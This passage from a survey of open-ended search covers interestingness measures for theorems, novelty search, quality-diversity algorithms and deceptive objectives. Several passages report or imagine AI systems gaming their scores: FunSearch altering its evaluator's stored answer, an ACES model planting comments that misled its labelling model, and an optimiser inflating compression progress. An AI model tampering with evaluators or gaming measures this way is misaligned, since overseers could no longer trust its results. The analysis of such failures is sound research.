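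In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) compared measures of interestingness with mathematicians' choices in Mathlib, a library of about 237,000 hand-written theorems with computer-checked proofs. Contributors mark some theorems as the main results of a file, curators put some on lists of important theorems, and some have names. Gangloff computed features of each theorem, such as the length of its proof and the height of the chain of results below it, and fitted weights to them. Separately, a language model rated how significant mathematicians would find each theorem.

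Each score below is the probability that a method ranks a theorem people singled out above one they did not, when both are from the same field of mathematics. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
| Height of the chain of results below | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| All features known once the proof exists | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
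| Language model shown the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| All features and the language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

All the features together did better than any single one, and adding the language model helped further. When the model was also given the proof, it matched the features except on the curated lists, where it did better. Gangloff attributes this to the information the model has about which results people teach and survey. Information about how often later theorems used a result added nothing. One shared set of weights kept between 91 and 99 per cent of the signal for each of the three groups, and preferences did not turn out to differ by field of mathematics.

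These results favour a fixed measure more than one might expect, because they suggest that much of what mathematicians value is visible in a theorem as soon as someone proves it. The case is weaker for definitions. The features scored only 0.609 at picking out the main definitions and the language model 0.549, while later use scored 0.677. Mathematicians seem to value a definition for what it makes possible, which nobody can read from its form. This is a serious gap in a fixed measure for an open-ended system, since a new definition can lead to a whole area of theorems that nobody could have stated before.

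### What a strong optimiser would produce

It is easier for a measure to predict what people chose than to guide a system optimised to score well on it. Zhang and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. No one has yet run a strong optimiser against all these measures and compared the results, but we can work out what some of them would reward.

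A machine that produces its own data could repeatedly make compression progress by scrambling a page of zeros with a short password, erasing the password and then searching for it. Before the search succeeds, the page looks like 1,000 bits of noise. Afterwards, it takes perhaps 60 bits to describe, so the machine has made 940 bits of progress and can start again with a new password. If it joined all the pages into one file, its latest breakthrough would always be recent, and continuing would look worthwhile under Herrmann and Schmidhuber's forecast. The machine's makers could count only data that it did not produce, but it might then try to guess other people's passwords.

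A task generator trained for a frozen judge's approval would produce tasks that sound interesting. Wording that wins approval once might win it again, since the judge isn't updated after a mistake. The comparison with the archive requires only that each task look different from its neighbours, so the same bridge might return as a temple ruin, a space station and a coral reef. Faldor and colleagues did not train their generator for the judge's approval, and the judge rejected very few tasks in the run they describe, so their results don't show how well it would work with a generator trained that way.

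The mathematical measures have shown weaknesses under mild optimisation pressure. One evolved function in FERMAT scored the concept of equality too highly, and the program produced many redundant or empty statements. Gangloff's weights favour long proofs of short statements, but according to the study, a routine computation can have that form, while Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes takes a few lines. A machine that maximised this measure might produce a great many long calculations.

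Gangloff also asked a language model to write dull variants, such as special cases and weaker versions, of 1,467 theorems that people had singled out. The weights picked out the original from its variants in 62 per cent of groups, largely because some features compared the theorem with the preceding text in its file, which had been written to lead up to it. Without those features, the weights picked the original in 33 per cent of groups, against 21 per cent by guessing. On kinds of variant that were not in the training data, they did little better than chance, and they ranked the special case above the original theorem. The measure can distinguish an important theorem from an ordinary lemma, but a machine could still satisfy it by producing many poor copies of important theorems.

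Combining measures helps because a candidate must satisfy several at once. The password trick would pass a test of compression progress but probably not a judge who had seen a few passwords, and learning progress would exclude an attractively described task that teaches the robot nothing. OMNI-EPIC also keeps its check for success separate from the reward that the robot maximises, so the robot has less opportunity to exploit the check. A strong optimiser could still search for candidates that score too high on every measure. If the makers noticed and added another test each time, the measure might keep working for a long time, but they could no longer claim to have written the criterion only once.

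Gangloff suggests that an explorer keep new definitions provisionally and judge them by their use. An explorer working alone could defeat this test by proving many trivial theorems that use its own definition, so the evidence of use would have to come from people or programs it does not control.

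## Novelty measured against an archive

The measures of interestingness discussed so far rely on a learner's progress, a judge's taste or a record of what mathematicians valued. A simpler measure rewards an artifact only for being far from what the search has already produced. The fixed-rule melody machine combines a measure of this kind with its test of whether a listener can hum the result. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe *novelty search*, an algorithm that rewards novelty alone.

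### Scoring by distance

Suppose a program is evolving controllers for a robot. In each round, it does the following:

1. It makes altered copies of the controllers in its current population.
2. It runs each controller and records a *behaviour descriptor*, a short list of numbers describing what the robot did, such as the position where it ended up.
3. It scores each controller by the average distance from its descriptor to the k nearest descriptors in the archive and the current population.
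4. It keeps the highest scorers as the next population, adds some of the new controllers to the archive, and starts again.

The score of a controller x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σᵢ dist(b(x), b(vᵢ)),

where b(x) is the descriptor of x, and v₁ to vₖ are its k nearest neighbours. Lehman and Stanley add a controller to the archive if its score is above a minimum. Other versions add the most novel controllers of each batch, or random ones. Doncieux, Paolo and colleagues (2020), in *Novelty Search makes Evolvability Inevitable*, compared these last two and found that both searches reached about as much of the space.

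Lehman and Stanley argue that a robot's body and surroundings limit what it can do, and that a vast number of different controllers produce the same behaviour, so a search for novelty need not wander forever among useless variations. A two-legged robot will at first produce new behaviour by falling over in various ways. Once the archive contains most of the ways to fall, the robot has to stay upright for a while to do anything new, even though the search doesn't reward walking itself.

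A behaviour's score depends on when the program computes it. Suppose behaviours are points on a line, k is 1, and the program measures novelty only against the archive. It compares two candidates, one at 2 and one at 9.

| Points in the archive | Novelty of the candidate at 2 | Novelty of the candidate at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 1 | 8 |
| 0, 1, 8.5, 10 | 1 | 0.5 |

At first, the archive's nearest point to 9 is 1, so the candidate at 9 scores much higher than the candidate at 2. After the search adds 8.5 and 10 to the archive, the candidate at 2 scores higher. The ranking has reversed, although the formula and the candidates are the same. Similarly, a machine that had written only waltzes would give a fugue a high score, but after a year of writing fugues it might rank a waltz above another fugue.

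Doncieux and colleagues tested how much this shifting matters. They used a simulated robot in a maze and a simulated arm that pushes a ball, and described each behaviour by the final position of the robot or the ball. They ran novelty search, saved the archive and population, and then restarted with random controllers, either letting the set of behaviours used for comparison keep changing as usual or freezing it. They measured how much of the space the population's offspring could reach and how evenly the offspring spread over it. Both measures dropped sharply at the restart, then soon recovered in the normal condition but stayed low in the frozen one.

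With a frozen archive, each place always gets the same score, so novelty search becomes an ordinary search for the maximum of a fixed function. The experiment shows that the changes in ranking greatly affect what the search can do.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Novelty search will keep a slow, clumsy robot if its behavior is new. *Quality-diversity search* instead collects many different solutions, each the best found of its kind. A well-known example is MAP-Elites. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) explains it using the problem of designing fast robots of every height and weight.

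The user chooses what to measure, such as a robot's height and weight, and divides the possible values into cells. Ten bands of each would make a hundred cells. The program puts some random designs into the cells they belong to, then repeatedly picks an occupied cell, makes an altered copy of its robot and measures the copy's height, weight and speed. The copy takes the cell for its height and weight if that cell is empty or if the copy is faster than the robot already there. Robots therefore compete only with others of similar height and weight.

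A copy may land in a different cell from its parent, so the fastest tall robot may descend from a short one. Researchers call this goal switching, although speed remains the standard in every cell. Some cells may stay empty, either because no robot could have that height and weight or because the search never finds one.

MAP-Elites uses its archive to choose which robots to keep, but doesn't steer the search toward any particular cell. CMA-ME steers the search by sampling solutions around a point and moving the point toward those that improve the archive most. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation MAP-Annealing* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2022) shows that this can drive the search away from the best region it has found. Suppose the solution in a cell scores 0.3 and the search finds one for the same cell that scores 99. The improvement is 98.7, so the search moves toward it. If the next solution in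 that cell scores 100, the improvement is only 1, and the search will probably move elsewhere.

Their own method, CMA-MAE, uses a *soft archive*, in which each cell has a threshold t. The program accepts a solution with score f if f is greater than t, and then moves the threshold part of the way toward that score:

t ← (1 − α)t + αf.

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves. The search maximizes f − t, the improvement of a solution's score f over the threshold t. Suppose t starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the search finds five solutions in a row that score 100 in one cell. The improvements are 100, 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25, so the reward for finding more solutions in that cell shrinks gradually. With the hard archive of CMA-ME, the improvements would be 100, 0, 0, 0 and 0. If α were 0, the threshold would never move and the search would just maximize the score.

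The soft archive can reverse a ranking, just as novelty search does. Suppose a solution in another cell, where the threshold is still 0, scores 60. At first, a solution that scores 100 in the first cell ranks higher, because it beats its threshold by 100 rather than 60. Once the program accepts that solution, the first cell's threshold rises to 50. A second solution that scores 100 there beats the threshold by only 50, so it ranks below the one that scores 60.

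If every possible solution scores 100, the improvement in a cell after n visits is 100 × 0.5ⁿ. This depends only on the number of visits, so the least visited cell always offers the largest improvement. Fontaine and Nikolaidis prove a general version of this for any constant score above the starting threshold and any α strictly between 0 and 1. When the objective gives no guidance, CMA-MAE therefore searches for cells it has seldom visited.

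### Where the search ends up

In *Novelty search*, Doncieux, Laflaquière and Coninx (2019) assert that the algorithm behaves in the long run like uniform random search in the behaviour space. Crowded regions score low, so the population moves to emptier ones, which then become crowded. They present this as a model and check that it is consistent with a classic experiment.

Uniform coverage of behaviours is very different from uniform sampling of controllers. If 99 per cent of controllers make the robot crash near the start, picking controllers at random will mostly produce crashes, whereas a uniform sample of final positions would include every part of the maze. Bowman and Grindrod (2022), in *Desperately Searching for Something*, report the claim as being about parameter space, which would make novelty search look much less useful than it is.

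Wiegand showed in *Population-Based Novelty Searches Can Converge* that simplified versions of novelty search converge to an *ε-net*, a set of points that are all more than a distance ε apart, with every point in the space within ε of at least one of them. Bowman and Grindrod grew an archive of 16-digit binary strings on a similar principle. Their program altered archived strings at random and kept a result only if it differed from every archived string in at least four places. The archive stopped growing at 478 of the 65,536 possible strings, because every other string was too close to one already there.

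In practice, coverage can be much less uniform. Salehi, Coninx and Doncieux (2022), in *Geodesics, Non-linearities and the Archive of Novelty Search*, built a toy problem in which every behaviour lies on a spiral. The search can move only along the spiral, but the novelty score measures straight-line distance, which favours the outer coils. Without an archive, the population collected near the outer edge. With an unlimited archive, it moved outwards, then back towards the centre, then out again in smaller and smaller swings, until the coverage evened out. Archives limited to 50, 100 or 200 behaviours were too small to push the population all the way back. The archive had to hold more than 1,000 behaviours for a single run to give reliable coverage.

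The population also has to be able to reach new behaviors. Doncieux and colleagues suggest that novelty search may fail when most changes to a controller break it, for example when nearly every robot in a maze hits a wall near the start.

A tendency towards even coverage seems well supported for bounded spaces with a large archive and a sensible measure of distance. Much of the evidence comes from one overlapping group of researchers working with small, bounded spaces. Wiegand's result supports the tendency independently, but for a simplified algorithm. Nobody has shown that it holds for something like the space of all melodies.

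In a bounded space, novelty search can keep moving after no unexplored regions remain. In Doncieux and colleagues' experiments, the selected controllers still behaved very differently from their parents long after the population had reached the whole available space, because the search was returning to regions that had become relatively sparse. Novelty search works badly without constantly changing rankings, but they do not guarantee lasting novelty.

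### Whether the aim has changed

The ranking of candidates determines which ones survive at any moment, and it depends on the whole history of the search. Two runs of the same program could favour opposite things because one had filled its archive near 0 and the other near 9. Someone who watched only which candidates survived, early and late in a run, might conclude that its makers had replaced the objective. Fontaine and Nikolaidis call the quantity their search climbs a "non-stationary" objective. In the frozen archive experiment, stopping the ranking from shifting made the search worse, so the shift is more than a matter of description.

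These points support calling the shift a kind of goal revision, but a thermostat's behavior changes in a similar way. It turns the heating on in the morning and off in the afternoon because the room's temperature has changed, even though nobody has touched the dial. In novelty search, the archive corresponds to the room's temperature, and the program never edits the function that computes a score from a candidate and an archive.

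The aim looks even more stable for the archive as a whole. Wiegand describes novelty search as driven by two constant objectives, spreading the archive over the space and packing it efficiently. Bowman and Grindrod call similar aims "meta-objectives". In quality-diversity search, the constant aim is to raise the total score of the best solutions in all the cells. When a solution that scores 99 replaces one that scores 0.3, the total rises by 98.7. When a solution that scores 100 then replaces the one that scores 99, the total rises by 1. The improvement that CMA-ME optimizes is therefore the amount a new solution adds to this total, whose definition stays fixed.

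Optimizing for improvement to the archive can even lead to a higher original score than optimizing that score directly. *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (2026) compares the two approaches in a space of behaviours that a model had learned in advance. CMA-ME's best solution scored higher than the best from a version of the same search that optimized only the score and settled on a local peak. One would expect this result if optimizing for improvement changes the search's method but not its aim.

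People also decide in advance what can count as a difference. *Discovering and Exploiting Sparse Rewards in a Learned Behavior Space* (2021) explains that researchers normally design the behaviour space by hand, using what they know of the system and the task. *Agent Spaces* (2021) concludes that the diversity such a search achieves depends on the practitioner's beliefs. Doncieux and colleagues described their maze robot by its final position. If they had used its final orientation, the robot could have produced every possible behaviour by turning on the spot, and the search would not have rewarded exploring the maze. Someone who knew either descriptor could have listed in advance many things the search would never reward, such as a more elegant route to a place the robot had already reached.

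The objection to calling this goal revision is therefore the stronger argument. It also suggests a practical test, which is to keep the archive fixed and check whether the ranking of two candidates can change. With a fixed formula and hand-chosen descriptors, it can't. The search's next ranking may be hard to guess, but anyone with a copy of the archive can compute it. Such a search stays at the bottom of the ladder of goal changes, where only the outputs change.

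### When the system learns what counts as different

The test has a different result when the system learns its own descriptors. AURORA, a quality-diversity algorithm for robots, starts from raw sensor data instead of a hand-picked list of features. An encoder, a program trained to compress data, reduces each robot's sensor readings to a few numbers that serve as its descriptor. According to *Relevance-guided Unsupervised Discovery of Abilities with Quality-Diversity Algorithms* (2022), AURORA searches for a while with one encoder, trains the encoder further on what it has found, and then recomputes the descriptor of every stored solution before searching again.

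Suppose two controllers for a robot arm push a ball to (3, 1) and (3, 7) on a table. An early encoder, trained on attempts in which the ball moved only from left to right, might record just the first coordinate. The two results would then look identical, so if one were in the archive, the other would have no novelty. A later encoder might record both coordinates, which would put the results 6 units apart. The result outside the archive would then count as novel, even though nothing had been added to the archive.

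A formula that takes only the candidate and the archive can't produce this change. One could write a larger, fixed function that also includes the encoder and its training, but its novelty score still couldn't reflect differences that the sensors don't detect. A robot without a microphone, for example, will never get a higher novelty score for making a new sound. *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation* (2021) reports that AURORA's performance depends on the sensor data, and that when the data contain more information than hand-coded descriptors, the learned space captures more features.

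Within those limits, the makers may not know which differences will matter. The encoder learns from the solutions in the archive, and the archive fills with whatever the current encoder treats as different, so an accident early in a run could influence the descriptors for a long time. AURORA is closest to the agents that acquire new goal spaces under a fixed drive. Its drive towards diversity and the procedure for training its encoder stay the same, but what counts as different changes in a way that nobody specified.

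A frozen foundation model falls between hand-chosen descriptors and learned descriptors that change during the search. The program that searched for artificial life compared images in a vision-language model's representation, which was learned but stayed fixed during the search. If the archive were also held fixed, the program's rankings would stay the same, as they would with hand-chosen descriptors. But its makers would find it much harder to predict what the search would overlook, because they can't read the learned descriptors as they can read "final position".

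Foundation models can also supply the candidates. *QD-Rec* (2026) describes a growing family of systems in which a frozen model is given an archive and proposes the next artifact, such as a piece of creative writing, a program or an agent design. In *DEI*, Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) gave this job to four different language models, which wrote programs to fight one another in the game Core War. The models shared their best programs after each round. Together they filled more of the archive, and with better programs, than an ensemble of copies of a single model with the same budget. The result comes from one game and a company's own preprint, but it suggests that a search can stall because its candidates are too similar. In that case, a new source of candidates may help more than a new measure of novelty.

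## Whether deceptive objectives must be abandoned

Novelty search never measures progress towards a goal, yet Lehman and Stanley proposed it partly as a way of reaching goals. They were concerned about *deceptive objectives*, whose scores lead a search away from the steps needed to reach them. One of their examples is a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around two fingers when the wearer pulls them apart. To get free, the wearer must first push the fingers together, which seems to trap them more firmly. A search that scored each move by the distance between the fingers would reject that first push.

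Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, made this a general claim: "Most ambitious objectives do not illuminate a path to themselves." Stanley and Lehman, in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, a book from 2015, extended it to the way societies fund science and educate children. The argument runs as follows:

1. Ambitious achievements depend on stepping stones.
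2. Stepping stones rarely resemble the achievements they lead to.
3. A search that scores artifacts by their closeness to the achievement will therefore discard the stepping stones.
4. So anyone searching for great innovations should drop the objective.

An online review, *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, imagines someone who set out to build a computer a thousand years ago. That person would probably not have started with vacuum tubes, which early computers needed but which came from research on electricity and radio waves. Lehman and Stanley also point out that humans look very little like their flatworm ancestors. They add that the more ambitious an objective is, the less its score helps guide a search.

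### Robots in a maze

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley evolved small neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. The robot had sensors for nearby walls and a kind of compass that pointed to the goal. One search rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal, measured in a straight line. Another rewarded them for finishing far from where other robots had finished. A third, the control, picked parents at random. All three used NEAT, an evolutionary algorithm that starts with simple networks and gradually adds to them.

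The mazes had dead ends that passed close to the goal, so a robot stuck in one could earn a high score for closeness. In the hard maze, the search had to go through robots with much lower scores before finding one that reached the goal. Lehman and Stanley also removed two of the hard maze's outer walls, which let the robot wander into empty space.

| What the search rewarded | Medium maze | Hard maze | Hard maze, two walls removed |
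|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 40 of 40 runs solved | 39 of 40 | 5 of 100 |
| Closeness to the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 100 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 | Not tested |

In the medium maze, novelty search tested about 18,000 robots on average before one reached the goal, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal tested about 56,000. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness did no better than picking parents at random.

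The researchers designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the results show that a sensible-looking score can fail badly, but not how often. Their experiment with a two-legged walking robot is a better test, because it uses a standard hard problem and a standard score, the distance travelled. Over 50 runs of each method, the best robots from the search for novelty walked an average of 4.04 metres in 15 seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those from the search for distance. More than 40 per cent of the runs that rewarded distance settled on robots that took fewer than four steps. A robot that falls a long way forward scores higher than one that moves its legs rhythmically but falls at once, even though walking needs rhythm.

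### Breeding a skull

Picbreeder, the website where visitors bred pictures, provides evidence from a search with no overall target. Stanley reports in *The Picbreeder Experiment* that after seven years, more than 1,000 users had evolved almost 10,000 pictures. Some look like faces, cars or butterflies. Lehman and Stanley report that the close ancestors of such pictures mostly looked like something else, and that users who tried to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated.

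Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether Picbreeder's software could find its own pictures again when they were set as targets. Each picture comes from a small network of mathematical functions that takes a pixel's position and returns its brightness. They chose six targets and replaced the human visitor with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target's pixels and the changes in brightness between neighbouring pixels. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation instead of Picbreeder's 15, for up to 30,000 generations.

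| Target | Generations it took originally | Successful runs, out of 20 | Average generations in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1 | 14 | 3,774 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | None succeeded |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | None succeeded |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | None succeeded |

The Skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Early ancestors of the original Eye looked nothing like an eye. The one run that found the Eye again went through pictures that resembled it, and took 400 times as many generations as the original.

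Even the successful runs produced worse networks. The original Crescent needed 7 functions and 7 connections, but the new versions averaged about 20 functions and 26 connections. Woolley and Stanley explain that the search improved the match one patch at a time, adding a little structure for each, so it never found the simple pattern behind the whole picture. This would matter in an open-ended search because later artifacts have to build on earlier ones.

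The algorithm can't have caused the failures, since it had produced all six pictures before. The score also worked when the task was easy. When the researchers supplied the right network for the Simple picture and left the search to tune five numbers, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Woolley and Stanley argue that a better measure of likeness would make the problem worse, because it would more heavily penalise the ancestors that look unlike the final picture.

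The comparison is still unfair to the search with a target. Woolley and Stanley chose the Skull after someone had found it among thousands of pictures. If Picbreeder had started again with new visitors, they would probably not have bred that skull either, and Woolley and Stanley call it "virtually impossible" for a person to evolve it again from scratch. The figure of 74 generations covers only the Skull's own line of descent, not everything else that visitors looked at. The visitors also had human eyesight and taste, so the two searches differed in how pictures were judged as well as in whether there was a target.

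Woolley and Stanley anticipate part of this criticism, replying that Picbreeder's real achievement is that it consistently produces interesting pictures, and that producing the same one twice doesn't matter. This is a good defence of Picbreeder, but its conclusion is weaker than the original argument's. It suggests that people who would be happy with any interesting picture do well without a target, but it doesn't show that someone who needs a skull should stop looking for one.

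### Where the premises are weak

Most people would agree that ambitious achievements depend on stepping stones, but people can sometimes work out the steps in advance. According to Andy Matuschak's notes on the book, it accepts objectives when they are modest. Lehman and Stanley acknowledge that researchers have guided searches to difficult goals through a series of easier tasks, but argue that this takes detailed knowledge of the problem, which nobody may have when the goal is ambitious enough.

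It is also unclear how often stepping stones resemble what they lead to. Vacuum tubes and flatworms are striking examples of ones that don't, but nobody has counted the cases in which an early version looked like a poor copy of the final one. Some stepping stones also score well under the final objective. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects researchers' accounts of surprising AI behaviour, including David Silver's account of AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. During 40 days of training, it discovered the corner sequences that human players had refined over centuries, then replaced some of them with its own. The human sequences were presumably good enough to win games at that stage, so the objective rewarded them before AlphaGo Zero found better ones.

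The weakest step in the argument is treating resemblance to the target as closeness to it. A score can instead measure how much work remains. Suppose one robot stops in a dead end, 10 metres from the goal in a straight line but 120 metres by walking distance, and another stops in the correct corridor, 40 metres away in a straight line but 70 by walking distance. A score based on straight-line distance favours the first robot, and one based on walking distance favours the second, though the objective in both cases is to reach the goal. A commenter on *[Book Review] Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* makes this objection and argues that finding a good estimate of the remaining distance probably works well as a general strategy.

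Lehman and Stanley's best reply is that calculating the walking distance requires a map, and an inventor has no map of future technology. This reply is strong for inventions that nobody can yet imagine, but weaker for problems where a system can learn from many attempts which positions tend to lead to success.

A better representation can also make an objective less deceptive. FunSearch, a program that Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, looked for large sets of points in a high-dimensional grid with no three points on a line. A language model wrote short programs that ranked the points, a fixed procedure built a set from each ranking, and an automatic evaluator checked the result. Alex Novikov, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues that FunSearch's creativity was "a product of hill climbing in the code space". A small change to a program can rearrange a whole set of points,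 so hill climbing could find improvements that moving one point at a time would miss. The researchers also noticed symmetries in the best programs and restricted the search to symmetric sets, which led to the largest improvement in 20 years in the known lower bound on the size of such sets.

More computing power helps too. Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem as one that a reasonable evolutionary algorithm won't solve in a reasonable amount of time, so whether a problem is deceptive depends partly on how much computation is available. The search for closeness solved the hard maze in 3 of 40 runs. If each new run had the same chance, 40 more would have about a 96 per cent chance of at least one success, and would test up to 10 million robots. When the search for novelty succeeded, it needed about 35,000 on average. Deception therefore greatly increased the computation needed to solve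 the maze, but didn't make the goal unreachable. A harder target may require far more computation than anyone has. The 20 failed attempts at the Skull generated about 90 million pictures in total.

Recent results in mathematics count against the strong claim that ambitious objectives prevent discovery. Dharna and colleagues cite two from 2026 on questions that mathematicians had already stated. One is AI-assisted work on Erdős problem 1196, and the other is an AI system's solution to a problem of Erdős and Graham about the irrationality of certain series. Stanley and Lehman could reply that people had spent decades building the methods these systems used, without these particular problems in mind. That seems right, but they would then be conceding that aiming at a target can work very well once enough stepping stones exist.

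### Where novelty alone falls short

Novelty is not necessarily a better guide than a deceptive objective. When Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls of the hard maze, the success rate of novelty search fell from 39 of 40 runs to 5 of 100. A robot could now do something new by stopping at a different spot in the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Lehman and Stanley reply that the search that rewarded closeness to the goal did no better, which is true but gives no reason to prefer novelty in such cases.

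Easily found but irrelevant novelty hurt novelty search much more than a larger space of possible behaviours did. In another test, each robot was described by its position at 200 moments instead of only at the end. This made the space vastly larger, but novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze about as quickly. Most research problems have nothing like the maze's outer walls to limit irrelevant variation, so a searcher who followed novelty alone could spend a lifetime on variations that nobody needs.

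Methods that keep an objective alongside novelty can avoid some of these problems, but they don't always perform best. Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment with another evolutionary algorithm and tried several combinations of rewards. Lehman and Stanley report that rewarding novelty alone found solutions fastest, while rewarding both novelty and closeness to the goal found more exact ones. They recommend using novelty search to find a rough solution and then an objective to refine it. Hyperagents, which always kept a benchmark score, did worse without their archive. That result supports keeping both stepping stones and a score, though no version tested rewarded only novelty.

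Lehman and Stanley conclude that a search can use many kinds of information besides distance to a target, and the experiments support this well. They don't claim that novelty search is generally better than search with an objective. They acknowledge that novelty search doesn't tend to improve a solution once it finds one, and that it may not suit problems such as classifying patterns.

### Three uses of an objective

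Much of the disagreement comes from using "objective" in three senses. An objective can be a *gradient*, a score used to pick the candidates closest to the target so that the search can build on them. It can also be a *filter*, a test used to decide which artifacts to keep. Or it can be someone's *purpose* in running the search. The same phrase, such as "reach the end of the maze", can describe all three.

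Deception is an argument against using the objective as a gradient. The dead ends in the hard maze misled the search because it chose the robots that stopped closest to the goal as parents. If the score had played no part in that choice, it could not have misled the search.

A filter does not have to reward closeness to the objective. In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled simulated optics experiments from standard laboratory parts, initially at random. It reported an experiment only if all the photons were maximally entangled, meaning their states were linked as strongly as possible. It also kept any set-up with a non-trivial entangled result as a new part for later experiments. According to Dharna and colleagues, Krenn expected states of at most nine dimensions, but the program found one with ten. Although the criteria for a useful result stayed fixed, the program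 could still collect stepping stones that Krenn had not foreseen.

But the filter has to be lenient enough. If Krenn had kept only set-ups nearly as good as the final one, the program would have lost the simpler parts it needed, and the problem of the gradient would have returned. Lehman and Stanley suggest viewing natural evolution as a search for novelty under the minimal criterion that an organism must reproduce. Large animals reproduce far more slowly than bacteria, but they still meet this criterion. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive applied a similarly lenient test to new agents.

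A search can keep its purpose even if the objective has no influence on which candidates reproduce. Lehman and Stanley wanted a robot that could reach the end of the maze, so their program checked every robot against that goal and stopped when one succeeded. Their purpose also influenced what they counted as novel. They described each robot by where it finished because they cared about reaching a place.

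A purpose can also reveal that a search has failed despite a high score. Novikov recalls that FunSearch once found where its evaluator kept the correct answer in memory and changed that answer to one that was easier to achieve. The researchers could recognise this as cheating because they wanted new mathematics, and the score was only a stand-in for that.

De Vladar's review of *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* summarises the book as saying that we must stop aiming at specific objectives "in order to fulfill ambitious goals". *Abandoning Objectives* ends almost the same way: "To achieve your highest goals, you must be willing to abandon them." This advice makes sense only for someone who still has the goals in some form.

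Stanley and Lehman could answer that the greatest innovations often served no purpose that anyone had at the start. In UCF's announcement of the book, Stanley calls its idea that our greatest achievements did not begin as objectives "radical". Nobody developed the vacuum tube to build a computer, and the visitor who first bred the Skull's ancestors was not trying to make a skull. But those visitors did want appealing pictures, and they kept this broader purpose as their ideas about what to breed next changed. Deception, such as a misleading score for a maze or a skull, gives a searcher a reason to stop steering by a specific target, but it doesn't establish whether the broader purpose must also change.

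### What the system has to give up

Lehman and Stanley argue that any single fixed goal is either deceptive, so progress stops short of it, or not very deceptive, so innovation ends once the search reaches it. This is convincing for a goal with an endpoint, such as the end of a maze, but it doesn't apply to a fixed criterion that no artifact can satisfy once and for all. For example, the endless row of switches that each add to or subtract from a reward has no highest score, and an agent can keep improving on it without being misled. Novelty search also follows such a criterion.

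Dharna and colleagues restate the case against fixed objectives alongside examples of AI systems exploiting their scores. They say that strictly following even a carefully specified objective may prevent the exploration that leads to complex and unexpected abilities. They want systems that can "transcend our expectations without escaping our intentions". This does not require abandoning objectives altogether, since a system can leave the expected path and still serve its intended purpose.

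Their examples also show that replacing a target with a reward for variety won't stop a system from exploiting its score. In a system called ACES, one language model wrote programming puzzles and another labelled the skills each puzzle required, so that the archive could collect many kinds of puzzle. The first model began adding comments that described its puzzles as needing sophisticated skills, and the second model labelled them accordingly. The archive filled up with apparently diverse puzzles that were in fact simple, unrelated scripts. The researchers fixed this by hiding the comments from the labelling model. They recognised the problem because they still wanted real puzzles, however high the archive scored for variety.

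A system that had to solve the hard maze could therefore follow Lehman and Stanley's advice without acquiring a new ultimate aim. When its score for closeness stopped improving, it could switch to rewarding novelty, keep robots that finished far from the goal, and check whether each new robot had reached it. The system would have stopped using the target to choose its next step, which is a change of method at level 1 of the ladder. If it also deleted the check, it would no longer be trying to solve the maze, and the search might pass over the goal and go on producing robots that stopped in slightly different places.

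## Why artificial-life and quality-diversity experiments stop producing novelty

Deceptive objectives can't be the only reason searches stall, because many artificial worlds have no objective and still stop producing anything new. In Tierra, which the biologist Tom Ray built around 1990, the organisms are small computer programs that copy themselves and compete for processor time, and nobody scores them. Some of the programs that evolved stole processor time from others, and some could do this only by cooperating with their neighbours. Researchers hoped that such worlds would keep producing novelty, as the biosphere has for about four billion years. But according to Standish's *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution*, Tierra and Avida, a similar system it inspired, both produced a rich diversity of organisms at first and then petered out.

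Standish measured the complexity of organisms in one Tierra run of six billion instructions, where complexity is roughly the number of an organism's instructions that affect its behaviour. The longest organisms grew from 80 to 526 instructions, but complexity didn't increase. An 80-instruction program present at the start had a complexity of about 70, and none of the other 25 types of organism he identified had more. The types that first appeared after 2.4 billion instructions had complexities between 26 and 44. One 397-instruction program had a complexity of only about 34.

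### Detecting a plateau

A *plateau* is the point after which a running system yields no further novelty by a stated measure. The best-known measures come from Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*. These *evolutionary activity statistics* count an innovation only if it persists, on the assumption that useless ones tend to disappear. An experimenter computes them as follows:

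1. Choose the components to follow, such as genotypes in a simulation or families of species in the fossil record.
2. Give each component i a counter, aᵢ(t), that rises by one for every time step in which the component exists.
3. Count the components present at time t. This is the diversity, D(t).
4. Add up their counters to get the total activity, and divide by D(t) to get the mean activity.
5. Choose a band of counter values, from a₀ to a₁, that is high enough to suggest a component is useful but low enough for it to be fairly new. The new activity is

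A_new(t) = (1/D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), summed over the components whose counters are in the band.

Suppose a population contains three genotypes that have existed for 10, 4 and 1 time steps. The diversity is 3, the total activity 15 and the mean activity 5. If the band runs from 3 to 5, only the second genotype counts as new, and the new activity is 4/3.

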